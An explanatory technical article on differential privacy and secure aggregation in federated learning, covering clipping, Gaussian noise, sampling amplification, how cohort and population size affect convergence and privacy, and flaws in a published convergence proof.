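# Differential privacy and secure aggregation in federated learning: how the number of users affects convergence and privacy

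## What do differential privacy and secure aggregation each protect, and from whom?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or institutions who hold it. A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients or users. Each client trains the model on its private data, and the server collects and merges the resulting changes. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016 for data on phones, where a typical product is the keyboard model that suggests the next word. Federated learning is called cross-device when the clients are very many phones or similar devices, and cross-silo when they are a few institutions, such as hospitals or banks.

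Keeping data on clients' devices doesn't fully protect privacy, because the model changes that a client sends back carry information about its data. Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer about one client by adding random noise during training. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to hide each client's changes from the server, which receives only their sum. Both work better with more clients, because the noise harms the model less when more clients share it, and one client's changes are harder to infer from a larger sum.

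### One round of federated averaging

The standard training procedure is federated averaging. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set it out as a series of rounds. The model is a list of d numbers, its parameters, and N clients make up the population that may take part. One round has four steps:

1. The server picks a random cohort of m clients and sends them the current model.
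2. Each client splits its data into small batches. For every batch it moves the parameters a short step in the direction that reduces the model's error, and it may go through its data several times.
3. Each client sends back the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received. This difference is its update, and it also has d numbers.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the model.

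Training repeats this for T rounds, often hundreds or thousands. Taking many local steps per round saves communication, which is the scarce resource on phones. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a method that takes a single step per round. The last step of each round matters for privacy because the server needs only the weighted sum of the updates, not the individual updates.

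A client computes its update from its data, so an observer can often work backwards from the update to the data. For example, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that in common word-prediction models, some parameters change only if the client typed a particular word, so the non-zero entries of the update reveal which words the client recently typed.

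A trained model can also leak its training data. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a review from a UK government unit, separates known attacks on updates from those on trained models. Attacks on updates have recovered nearly perfect copies of training images from several kinds of model. Attacks on trained models don't need access to the training process, and have extracted training images from an image classifier and passages of training text from the language model GPT-2. CDEI calls protecting the updates "input privacy" and limiting what the trained model reveals "output privacy", and a system can have either without the other.

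### What the two numbers in differential privacy mean

Suppose someone runs the whole training procedure twice, once with a given person's data and once without. Because the procedure involves chance, each version has its own probability distribution over possible models. Differential privacy requires the two distributions to be close. In the form that McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, use for training, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two adjacent datasets D and D′ and any set E of outputs,

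Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Adjacent datasets differ by one protected unit, such as one person. Smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

When δ = 0, the definition limits how much an attacker's belief can change. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a blog post by Ted, describes an attacker who knows everyone's data except the target's and wants to know whether the target is in the dataset. Seeing the output can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7, so a suspicion of 50% can rise to at most 73%, and one of 10% to 23%. At ε = 8, the factor is close to 3,000 and a suspicion of 10% could rise to 99.7%, so the guarantee is very weak.

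That is the worst case over every mechanism with ε = 8, and the noise used in machine learning gives stronger protection. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) examines an image classifier trained at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If an attacker may wrongly accuse 10% of the people whose data the model did not use, the best possible attack identifies at most 61% of those whose data it did use. The values of ε and δ alone could not rule out an attack that identifies more than 99.9%. At ε = 1 and the same δ, the paper's conversion tables give 15 to 16%, compared with 10% for accusing people at random. An attacker therefore gains little at ε = 1 and substantially more at ε = 8, though still well short of certainty. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practitioners' guide, similarly rates the protection as strong for ε up to 1 and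 reasonable for ε up to 10.

The δ term allows for rare failures. In the worst case, each record has a probability δ of being completely exposed, so *How to DP-fy ML* recommends a δ far below one divided by the number of records. With a million records, δ = 10⁻⁵ would allow ten complete exposures on average. Gaussian noise, the kind usually used in training, does not fail this way. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026) shows that an attacker's belief can approach certainty under Gaussian noise but never reaches it. Values of ε are comparable only at equal δ. Gomez and colleagues give a case in which ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

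Two properties make differential privacy usable for training. First, further computation on a protected output cannot weaken the guarantee, so if the noisy sum in every round is private, the finished model is too. Second, the total privacy loss across rounds can be bounded. The simplest bound adds up the ε of every round, which gives a very large total over a thousand rounds, so researchers use tighter accounting methods such as zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP).

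Differential privacy limits only what others can learn from including a person's own record in the data. De Fondeville gives the example of Alice, a long-term smoker. A study that links smoking to lung cancer raises anyone's estimate of her risk, whether or not she took part.

### Clipping and Gaussian noise

To hide one client's influence, the server first has to know how large that influence can be. Neural-network updates have no natural maximum length, so McMahan and colleagues, in the 2017 paper, impose one. Each client shortens its update Δ to a clipping norm S:

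clipped update = Δ · min(1, S / ‖Δ‖).

The update (3, 4) has length 5. Clipping it with S = 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but length 1. Updates already shorter than S stay the same. After clipping, adding or removing one client moves the sum of the updates by at most S.

The Gaussian mechanism then adds to each of the d numbers in the sum an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation zS, where z is the noise multiplier. For a single release with ε below 1, the classical formula in *How to DP-fy ML* amounts to

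z = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ this gives z ≈ 9.7. Training runs often use a z near 1, because each round samples only a small random part of the population and better accounting methods include the effect of this sampling. The noise depends on z and S, not on the number of clients, so it affects the average less when the cohort is larger.

Lowering the clipping bound S reduces the noise required but shrinks more of the updates, which distorts their average. McMahan and colleagues found no rule for choosing S and tuned it by experiment.

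### One record or everything a client holds

The definition of differential privacy doesn't specify the unit it protects, and the meaning of ε depends heavily on that choice. Record-level privacy protects a single training example, while user-level privacy protects all of one client's data. The difference is large for a keyboard, because one person may contribute thousands of words and may type the same secret phrase several times. Hiding one of those examples does little for that person if the rest remain visible.

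Converting a record-level guarantee into a user-level one makes it much weaker. *How to DP-fy ML* gives an example in which each user contributes at most 20 examples and training satisfies ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ for each example. The resulting user-level guarantee is ε = 40 with δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, and ε = 40 is close to no guarantee. Federated averaging avoids this conversion because each client combines all its data into one update, and clipping that update bounds the client's entire contribution.

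When the users are hospitals, record-level privacy may be more useful than user-level privacy. User-level privacy would conceal whether a hospital took part at all, while the patients care about their own records. Even record-level privacy is more complicated when a patient has files at two hospitals. Published ε values can also be based on different definitions of adjacency. The same ε is roughly twice as strong if adjacent datasets differ by replacing a record as it is if they differ by adding or removing one.

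### Who adds the noise

In central differential privacy, clients send their plain updates to the server, which adds noise once, to the sum. Clients have to trust the server not to share their updates and to add the noise it claims to add. In return, this method needs less noise for a given ε than any other, except more elaborate methods that imitate it.

With local differential privacy, clients don't have to trust the server. Each client adds enough noise to its update to protect it even from someone who sees that update alone. The idea comes from randomised response, a technique for sensitive surveys that Warner published in 1965. Ted illustrates it with a question about illegal drugs. Each respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, they flip again and answer yes or no depending on the result. A drug user says yes with probability 75% and anyone else with probability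 25%. The ratio of three between these probabilities corresponds to ε ≈ 1.1, and no single answer proves that someone uses drugs. The surveyor can still estimate the total, since 400 yes answers out of 1,000 imply that about 30% of respondents use drugs. Such estimates need many respondents because each one adds enough noise to protect their own answer. The same holds for model updates, where local noise usually reduces accuracy far more than central noise does.

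Distributed differential privacy lies between these arrangements. Each client adds too little noise to protect its own update, but secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates, in which the combined noise reaches the required amount. *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, from the US standards institute NIST, notes that participants have to add their noise correctly. Clients therefore have to trust the cryptographic protocol and the honesty of enough other clients, but they don't have to trust the server with their updates.

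### Secure aggregation with three clients

Secure aggregation adds a mask to each client's value, and the masks cancel when the server sums the values. In the simplest protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of clients agrees on a random number that is hidden from the server. One client adds the number to its value and the other subtracts it. All arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock.

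In an example with three clients, A, B and C hold the private values 5, 8 and 3, and the arithmetic wraps around at 100. A and B agree on the mask 37, A and C on 62, and B and C on 81.

| Client | Private value | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 37 + 62 | 104, which wraps to 4 |
| B | 8 | − 37 + 81 | 52 |
| C | 3 | − 62 − 81 | −140, which wraps to 60 |
| Sum | 16 | 0 | 116, which wraps to 16 |

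The server adds 4, 52 and 60 modulo 100 and gets the correct total of 16. The three numbers reveal nothing else about the private values. They are equally consistent with 10, 2 and 4, using masks of 0, 94 and 50, and with every other set of values that sums to 16. If the masks are truly random, this holds however much computing power the server has. A real update has d numbers, which the clients round to whole numbers before repeating the procedure for each one with fresh masks. If a client drops out halfway, its masks no longer cancel, and the full protocol needs extra steps to repair the sum.

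In the keyboard example, a server that sees only the sum can tell that someone in the cohort typed a certain word, but not who. Because the sum is exact, if B and C gave the server their values, it could subtract 8 and 3 from 16 to get A's 5. NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* describes other ways to hide updates from the server: encryption that allows addition without decryption, and trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas of a processor. All of these methods, including secure aggregation, provide only input privacy.

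### Which tool answers which adversary

The usual adversary in this literature is the honest-but-curious server. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn about users from what it receives. The definition also fits an intruder who can copy everything on the server but cannot change its code. Other clients see less. They receive the model at the start of each round they join, and they can estimate the average update between two successive models by comparing them. Someone with access to only the finished model sees its parameters, or perhaps just its predictions.

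Secure aggregation does not protect against someone who has access to the finished model. It changes how the server computes the sum but, apart from rounding, not the sum itself, so the model memorises as much as it would without cryptography. Only noise combined with clipping formally limits this memorisation. NIST cites Carlini and colleagues, who extracted social security numbers from language models and found that training with differential privacy stopped the attack.

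Central noise has the opposite gap. It protects the model's readers, while the server still receives every update in the clear.

When the server is the adversary, either secure aggregation or local noise can keep it from reading a client's true update. *How to DP-fy ML* favours secure aggregation where the protocol is trustworthy, because the server doesn't need to see individual updates, so there is little reason to degrade each one with noise. However, the server then sees an exact sum, with no formal limit on what that sum reveals. Adding noise on the clients as well provides that limit. If the server instead adds the noise after secure aggregation, it still sees the exact sum, which is why the table lists the two combinations separately.

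| Protection | What the server can learn | What other clients can learn | What a reader of the finished model can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every client's update, and any data it can reconstruct from that update | Whatever the successive models reveal, without a formal limit | Whatever the model has memorised, without a formal limit |
| Secure aggregation alone | The exact sum of each round, but no single update | Same as with no protection | Same as with no protection |
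| Central noise alone | Every client's update | An amount limited by (ε, δ), if the server really adds the noise | An amount limited by (ε, δ), on the same condition |
| Local noise alone | Noisy single updates, each within the limit (ε, δ) | An amount limited by (ε, δ) | An amount limited by (ε, δ), from a less accurate model |
| Secure aggregation, with noise from the server | The exact sum of each round, but no single update | An amount limited by (ε, δ), if the server really adds the noise | An amount limited by (ε, δ), on the same condition |
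| Secure aggregation, with noise from the clients | The noisy sum of each round, within the limit (ε, δ) | An amount limited by (ε, δ), slightly weaker because each client knows its own share of the noise | An amount limited by (ε, δ), if enough clients add their share |

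## Why does privacy noise slow training more when fewer users take part?

Under central differential privacy, the server adds the same amount of noise to the sum of the updates however many clients contribute. It then divides by the number of clients, so more noise remains in the average when fewer take part. With a noisier average, the server must take smaller steps, so training needs more rounds, and more rounds require more noise for the same privacy guarantee. Drawing each round's clients at random from a large population reduces this effect. In some settings, the size of the population then matters more than the number of clients in each round.

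### Noise on the sum and noise on the average

Clipping limits each client's influence on the sum to S, so the noise added to the sum has standard deviation zS per parameter, regardless of how many clients take part. Averaging over m clients reduces this standard deviation to zS/m, so the average is noisier when m is smaller.

Across a model's d parameters, independent errors of this size form a noise vector with a length close to √d · zS/m. With d = 1,000,000, S = 1 and z = 1, that length is about 1,000/m. The average update has a length of at most 1, which it reaches only if all clients send the same full-length update.

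With local differential privacy, each of the m clients adds independent noise of standard deviation zS to its own update. The noise terms partly cancel when summed, so the noise has a standard deviation of √m · zS in the sum and zS/√m in the average. Both are √m times as large as under central noise.

| Cohort m | Length of the noise vector, central | Length of the noise vector, local |
|---|---|---|
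| 10 | 100 | 316 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |

When each client adds its own noise (local noise), it takes m² clients to get an average as accurate as m clients get when a trusted server adds the noise (central noise). A million clients with local noise therefore get an average no more accurate than 1,000 clients with central noise. The survey *Belt and Braces* explains that distributed differential privacy can close this gap by using cryptography instead of relying on a trusted server.

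Local noise may have to be twice as large. Van Dijk and Nguyen (2023), in *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy*, trace this factor to the pair of datasets that the attacker tries to tell apart. If one dataset contains an extra client, the two sums differ by at most S. If one client's update replaces another's, the two updates may point in opposite directions, and the sums can differ by 2S. Under local differential privacy, the client's participation is already visible to the server, so the noise has to hide which update the client sent. It must therefore cover a difference of 2S, which doubles the local lengths in the table to 632, 200, 63 and 20.

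### The effect on a single round

A standard inequality for smooth functions shows what this noise does to training. Let F(w) be the model's average loss at parameters w, and suppose that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then for any new parameters w′,

F(w′) ≤ F(w) + ∇F(w) · (w′ − w) + (L/2) · ‖w′ − w‖².

In the simplest case, each client sends one gradient, clipping leaves it unchanged, and the server subtracts η times the noisy average from the parameters, where η is the step size. The noise is as likely to point uphill as downhill, so on average it drops out of the middle term. It stays in the squared term, because a random push in any direction makes the step longer. Averaging over the noise and the choice of clients gives

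E[F(w′)] ≤ F(w) − η‖∇F(w)‖² + (Lη²/2) · (‖∇F(w)‖² + v/m + d·z²S²/m²),

where v measures how much the clients' gradients differ from one another.

The term η‖∇F(w)‖² is the round's progress, v/m is the sampling error present in any training on a random cohort, and d·z²S²/m² comes from the privacy noise. Halving the cohort doubles the sampling error and quadruples the privacy term. Clipping keeps v at or below S², so the privacy term is larger whenever m is below d·z², which is a million clients in the example. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) also treated sampling error as minor compared with the privacy noise. They trained language models with 4.5 to 778 million parameters and predicted the loss from model size, number of steps and the noise on the average gradient.

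A smaller step size limits the damage but requires more rounds. Progress per round shrinks in proportion to η, while the noise term shrinks in proportion to η². If the server divides η by 100 and runs 100 times as many rounds, it covers the same distance, but the independent noise from those rounds partly cancels. Let r be the length of the noise divided by the length of the gradient. If we ignore sampling error, the guaranteed progress per round at the best step size is 1/(1 + r²) of that in a noise-free round.

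For a gradient of length 1, central noise multiplies the number of rounds by about 10,000 with a cohort of 10 users, by 101 with 100, by 2 with 1,000 and by 1.01 with 10,000. Local noise multiplies it by about 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 for the same cohort sizes. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, quote a convergence theorem with the same factor as central noise, 1 + d·z²/m² for S = 1.

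These multiples are pessimistic in that the inequality assumes the greatest curvature, L, in all million directions. If the loss curves strongly in only a few of them, noise in the others does little harm. *How to DP-fy ML* cites results with a weaker dependence on d for some kinds of loss, such as those of generalised linear models.

However, these multiples are too low for later training, because the gradient shrinks as the model improves and the noise stays the same. Once the gradient's length has fallen to 0.1, the multiple for 1,000 clients rises from 2 to 101. *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Geyer, Klein and Nabi, 2017) reports a similar pattern in simulations of clients holding images of handwritten digits. Early in training, the clients' updates were large and similar, and a small cohort was enough. Later, the updates differed more and partly cancelled out, and the model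 improved only with larger cohorts.

Early rounds may tolerate even more noise than Geyer and colleagues state. They give the variance of the noise on the average as z²S²/m, but their formula divides the noise by m, so the variance is z²S²/m². When they reduced z and m together and held z²/m constant, they therefore increased the noise on the average, yet an early round still gained almost as much accuracy as before.

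### More rounds require more noise

Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) expresses the total privacy loss as a single number, ρ. Each round that a client is certain to join adds 1/(2z²) to ρ, where z is the noise multiplier, so T such rounds add T/(2z²). To keep ρ fixed, z has to grow in proportion to √T, which means that four times as many rounds require twice as much noise in each round. At ρ = 1, which corresponds to ε ≈ 7.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, 100 rounds need z ≈ 7 and 10,000 rounds need z ≈ 71.

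A small group therefore can't make up for its size by training longer. Suppose all clients join every round, so that z² = T/(2ρ). Putting this into the inequality and adding up the guaranteed progress of T rounds gives a total that rises with T but never exceeds

ρ · m² · ‖∇F‖⁴ / (L · d · S²).

If L = 1, ρ = 1 and the gradient's length stays at 1 in the example, the limit on guaranteed progress with 100 clients is 2% of the progress of one noise-free round. The limit rises to 2 noise-free rounds with 1,000 clients, 200 with 10,000 and 20,000 with 100,000. Ten times as many clients allow a hundred times as much guaranteed progress. Actual training can go further than this worst-case guarantee, especially if the loss is flat in most directions, but the quadratic dependence on the number of clients comes from the noise itself.

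### Drawing the cohort from a larger population

In most cross-device training, only a small fraction of clients joins each round. If clients join at random and the attacker never learns which ones joined, the attacker can't tell whether a given client's data was used in a given round. This uncertainty strengthens the privacy guarantee, an effect called privacy amplification by sampling.

Suppose each client joins with probability q = m/N. By the sampling rule that Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, use for records, a round with privacy parameter ε for its participants has the parameter

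ln(1 + q · (e^ε − 1))

for the population as a whole. With q = 1/100, ε = 0.1 falls to about 0.001 and ε = 1 falls to 0.017. But ε = 5 falls only to 0.91. Sampling protects best when each round already has plenty of noise.

Räisä and colleagues prove that as the number of rounds T grows, the noise level z needed for a given (ε, δ) becomes proportional to q. Their argument follows a single client whose update enters the sum with probability q, so on average the sum contains q times that update. More rounds require a larger z, and eventually the noise is much larger than the variation caused by the client joining or staying away. Each round then looks almost the same as one in which the client always joins but sends an update q times as long, which takes q times as much noise to hide.

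For a fixed privacy loss ρ, this gives

z ≈ (m/N) · √(T/2ρ), and therefore zS/m ≈ (S/N) · √(T/2ρ).

The noise on the average depends only on the population, the number of rounds and the privacy target, because the cohort size m cancels out. For example, with a population of N = 1,000,000, T = 10,000 rounds and a privacy target of ρ = 1, a cohort of 100,000 needs a noise multiplier of z ≈ 7.1, and a cohort of 50,000 needs z ≈ 3.5. In both cases, the noise vector for a million-parameter model has length 0.07. If the population is 100,000 and the cohort is 10,000, z is again 7.1, but the noise vector has length 0.7.

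A larger cohort still reduces the sampling error v/m, so it never lowers accuracy at a fixed number of rounds. Räisä and colleagues conclude that the benefit of sampling is that it saves computation. Using every client in every round would give an average at least as accurate for the same privacy, but the entire population would have to do work each round.

The comparison changes slightly if the total work is fixed instead of the number of rounds. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) compares k steps on small batches with one step on a batch k times as large. The single step uses a step size k times as large, and z has to grow by a factor of √k. Both options then add the same total noise to the model.

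### When sampling no longer reduces the noise

The proportional rule fails when z is small. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, calculated ε for many combinations of z, q and T that the rule treats as equally private. The values agreed when z was above about 2. Below that, ε rose steeply, and below about 0.5 no meaningful guarantee remained.

In a formula that Sander and colleagues quote from earlier work, the privacy loss over many rounds depends on e^(1/z²) − 1, where z is the noise level. This is close to 1/z² only when z is large. The two quantities are 0.28 and 0.25 at z = 2, but 54 and 4 at z = 0.5. With so little noise, a client's update stands out in any round it joins, so uncertainty about whether it joined no longer protects the client.

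*How to DP-fy ML* puts the turning point near a cohort of

m ≈ N · √(ε/T).

For N = 1,000,000, T = 10,000 and ε = 8, the threshold is a cohort of about 28,000 clients. Above it, enlarging the cohort barely reduces the noise on the average. Below it, z can fall only slightly as the cohort shrinks, so enlarging the cohort reduces the noise on the average almost in proportion to 1/m.

Cohorts of a few thousand phones can easily fall below this point. In their main experiment, McMahan and colleagues had 763,430 users and selected about 5,000 per round for roughly 5,000 rounds, which gave ε = 4.6. The turning point for these numbers is about 23,000. In such a system m doesn't cancel, so the calculation at the start of this section is the better guide.

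Below the turning point, cohort size mainly determines the noise, and population size mainly determines ε. McMahan and colleagues show this in calculations that all use z = 1 and δ = 1/N^1.1. The last column adds the length of the noise vector for a million parameters and S = 1.

| Population N | Cohort m | ε after 1,000 rounds | ε after 10,000 rounds | ε after 1,000,000 rounds | Length of the noise vector |
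|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 7.50 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 8.13 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 3.06 | 8.49 | 187 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1 |

Raising the cohort from 1,000 to 10,000 in a population of a million cuts the noise tenfold but raises ε after 10,000 rounds from 1.39 to 8.49. Raising the population from 100,000 to 1,000,000 and the cohort from 100 to 1,000 also cuts the noise tenfold but leaves ε almost unchanged. These ε values come from a 2016 accounting method that overstates privacy loss, mostly for short runs. *How to DP-fy ML* reports that, for a million records, batches of 5,000 and z = 1, a newer method lowers ε from 1.2 to 0.59 after one pass through the data, but only from 4.95 to 4.62 after 100 passes.

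Sampling also gives no protection against anyone who sees which clients took part, including a server that picks the cohort. This matters under distributed noise, which is meant to protect clients from the server too. The privacy loss against the server then depends on how many rounds a client joins. If every client joins qT rounds, z has to be √(qT/2ρ), which is 1/√q times its value with secret sampling. In the example with 50,000 clients per round from a population of a million, z rises from 3.5 to 16 and the noise vector's length from 0.07 to 0.32. Someone who sees only the finished model doesn't see the cohorts, so the same training run can have a small ε against that person and a larger one against the server.

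Random sampling is also hard to carry out on phones. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) points out that the number of available devices varies widely over time, so the server may be unable to draw a uniform sample from the population. The paper proposes a training method that links the noise of successive rounds and needs no sampling. In *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* (2022), each available client instead decides by chance whether to join, and can track its own privacy loss without knowing how many others took part. The server no longer controls the cohort, but it still learns who joined if it receives an identifiable message from every participant.

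### Too few clients per round, too few in total, or too little data each

"Few users" can describe several problems with different remedies. If the population is large but the cohort is small, the server can enlarge the cohort. This uses more communication and more computing time on the clients' devices. It also weakens privacy somewhat, which a slightly larger z can restore. The size of the population limits how much this remedy helps, since McKenna and colleagues found that increasing only the batch or only the number of people brings diminishing returns, while increasing both together kept reducing the noise.

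If the population is small, the server soon runs out of users to add to each round. Twenty hospitals that all join every round have m = N = 20. At z = 1, the noise vector of a million-parameter model has length 50. With everyone taking part, sampling cannot reduce the privacy loss, and even a second round requires a larger z for the same guarantee. Recruiting more participants helps with both the noise and the privacy loss. Sander and colleagues found that doubling the dataset halves ε and also gives a better model, provided that z and the batch size are well chosen. McKenna and colleagues estimate that efficiently training a billion-parameter language model could take data from a billion people at ε ≈ 10, with one text sequence from each.

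The effect of having little data per client depends on the unit of privacy. Under user-level privacy, the noise depends on the number of clients, regardless of how much data each one holds. Suppose 10,000 records are split among either 1,000 clients with 10 records each or 10 clients with 1,000 each. With central noise at z = 1 and everyone taking part, the noise vector has length 1 with 1,000 clients and 100 with 10 clients. Clients with only 10 records compute less reliable updates, which raises the sampling error v/m, but averaging over 1,000 clients reduces that error as well as the noise.

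Under record-level privacy, the amount of data each client holds matters much more, because averaging gradients over many records reduces the influence of each one, so less noise is needed to hide it. In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, where each client adds its own noise, the noise variance is inversely proportional to the square of the client's number of records if the client samples the same fraction of them each time. The standard deviation of the noise for a hospital with 10,000 patient records is therefore about one hundredth of that for a hospital with 100. The variance also grows in proportion to the number of rounds the client joins. A few institutions with large datasets can thus train under record-level privacy even where user-level noise would prevent the model from learning.

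### The bias from clipping

The calculation for a single round left out the effect of clipping, which shortens the largest updates and can shift the average. Suppose a model has one parameter, nine clients send an update of 0.5 and one sends −9. The true average is −0.45. Clipping with S = 1 turns −9 into −1 and the average into +0.35, so the model moves in the wrong direction. More clients in the same proportions don't help, since 9,000 sending 0.5 and 1,000 sending −9 give the same result. *Private training in quantum machine learning* (2026) splits the error of private training into its parts and likewise finds that the clipping bias, unlike the other terms, doesn't shrink with larger batches.

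Clipping bias is most likely to cause problems when clients hold very different data, because the minority with unusual data tend to send long updates. Raising S to 9 would remove the bias in the example but would also make the noise nine times as large. Van Dijk and Nguyen note that the noise on the sum can grow in proportion to the batch size without changing the noise on the average. With a larger cohort, the server can therefore raise S, which reduces the bias, or raise z, which strengthens the privacy guarantee. With a small cohort, it has to accept more bias, more noise or a weaker guarantee.

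## What do the convergence theorems prove about the number of users?

The inequality in the previous section covers a single round. A convergence theorem covers many rounds and bounds how far the final loss can be above the lowest possible loss, F*. Most such theorems are upper bounds, which guarantee that one particular method does at least as well as the bound. Another method, or a sharper analysis of the same one, may do better, so an upper bound can't prove that training with few users must fail. That requires a lower bound, which applies to every method with the same privacy guarantee, at least on the hardest data.

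For estimating an average, the upper and lower bounds on the error agree closely. With N users, the squared error from privacy is proportional to 1/N² if a trusted server adds the noise, and to 1/N if each client protects its own data. An early convergence theorem for federated training also suggests that more users improve convergence, although its proof contains several mistakes.

### Noising before aggregation

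Wei, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy*, analyse a method in which clients add noise before the server averages their models. In each round, all N clients train on their own data, clip the whole model's parameter vector, rather than the update, to length S, add Gaussian noise and upload the result. Each client holds at least n records, and the privacy guarantee protects single records.

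The server is honest in this analysis. The adversary is an outsider who intercepts at most u uploads from each client and all T models that the server sends out. Wei and colleagues argue that one record can move a client's model by at most 2S/n, and the average of N models by at most 2S/(nN). With c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), they arrive at two requirements for the noise on each parameter:

- a standard deviation of 2cuS/(nε) on every upload
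- a standard deviation of 2cTS/(nNε) on the average

Averaging the updates of N clients divides the standard deviation of their noise by √N, to 2cuS/(n√N · ε). This is enough noise to protect the average if the number of rounds T is at most u√N. Otherwise, the server adds the rest. With 50 clients and u = 1, the server has to add noise if training lasts more than seven rounds.

The proof assumes that each client's loss is convex, that its slope never exceeds β and that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The overall loss must also satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality,

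F(w) − F* ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖² / (2a),

for some a > 0. This rules out plateaus, because the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. For T > u√N, Theorem 2 then gives

E[F(w_T)] − F* ≤ P^T · Θ + (κ₁T/ε + κ₀T²/ε²) · (1 − P^T).

Here Θ is the initial gap, and P is the factor by which a noise-free round shrinks it. The constant κ₁ is proportional to 1/(n√N), and κ₀ to 1/(n²N). Having more clients therefore reduces both noise terms, as does a larger ε. Extra rounds shrink the initial gap but increase the noise, so there is an optimal number of rounds.

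### Errors in the proof

Before summing over rounds, Wei and colleagues show that one round changes the gap by at most λ‖∇F‖² plus noise terms. The number λ depends on the curvature L, how much the clients differ, and a penalty that keeps each client's model close to the current one. They then replace ‖∇F‖² with 2a · (F − F*), which gives P = 1 + 2aλ.

Talaei and Izadi (2024), in *Comments on "Federated Learning with Differential Privacy"*, object that this step misuses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality by substituting a smaller quantity where an upper bound needs a larger one. They are right if λ is positive, but if λ is negative, multiplying by it reverses the inequality and the step is valid. The theorem guarantees convergence only when P is below 1, which requires a negative λ, so the objection doesn't affect that guarantee.

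Talaei and Izadi's corrected bound is

Θ + λβ²T + k₁T²/ε + k₀T³/ε²,

where k₁ and k₀ fall with N in the same way as κ₁ and κ₀. If λ is positive, this bound starts at Θ and only rises, so it guarantees no progress. If λ is negative, it overstates the progress, because it replaces ‖∇F‖² with its largest possible value, β². With Θ = 1, λβ² = −0.1 and negligible noise, the bound is −1 after 20 rounds, although no model can have a loss below the minimum. For negative λ, the original argument is the better one.

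Requiring λ to be negative is restrictive when clients' data differ. The proof measures their differences by a factor B, where B² − 1 is the mean squared difference between the clients' gradients and the overall gradient ∇F, divided by ‖∇F‖². Near the best model, ∇F approaches zero, so B grows without limit unless every client's gradient vanishes there too. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence all the way to the minimum only if one model is best for all clients.

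In a separate mistake, which Talaei and Izadi repeat, the proof computes the length of the noise vector from the number of clients N instead of the number of parameters d. The network in the simulations has 203,530 parameters, so with 50 clients the formula understates the squared length by a factor of about 4,000. The mistake also distorts the effect of adding clients. If the length is computed from d, κ₁ falls as 1/N and κ₀ as 1/N², as in the paper's own Theorem 3 when every client takes part.

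The term in T/ε is not even necessary, because on average only the squared length of the noise affects the loss, as in the one-step inequality. With both repairs, and still accepting the paper's noise levels, the bound becomes

P^T · Θ + [2L · d · c²S²T² / (n²N²ε²)] · (1 − P^T)/(1 − P).

Suppose P = 0.9, Θ = 1 and the other constants make the noise term T²/N² · (1 − P^T). The best number of rounds, T, is then 28 with 100 clients, 64 with 1,000 and 103 with 10,000, and the corresponding bounds are 0.13, 0.0053 and 0.00013. The best T grows slowly because the starting gap shrinks exponentially, so relatively few extra rounds bring it down to around the lower noise level.

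Wei and colleagues also add more noise than long training requires. They split ε evenly over the rounds, so the noise's standard deviation grows in proportion to T, but under zCDP accounting it would need to grow only in proportion to √T. If the noise term in the example were T/N² instead of T²/N², 100 clients could train for 66 rounds and reach a bound of 0.008 instead of 0.13. The simulations use ε between 50 and 100. The noise chosen for ε = 60 over 25 rounds would give ε ≈ 19 under zCDP at the same δ of 0.01.

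But that figure relies on the claim that one record moves a client's model by at most 2S/n, and the argument for that claim is wrong. The paper treats the model that minimises the average loss as the average of the models that minimise the loss on each record. For example, a client might have 100 records and a one-parameter model, with a loss of w² on each of 99 records and 99(w − 1)² on the last. The average of the 100 minimisers is 0.01, but the average loss has its minimum at 0.5. If the last record's loss changes to 99(w + 1)², the minimum moves to −0.5. With S = 1, the claimed limit is 0.02, but changing one record has moved the model by 1, so the noise is 50 times too small.

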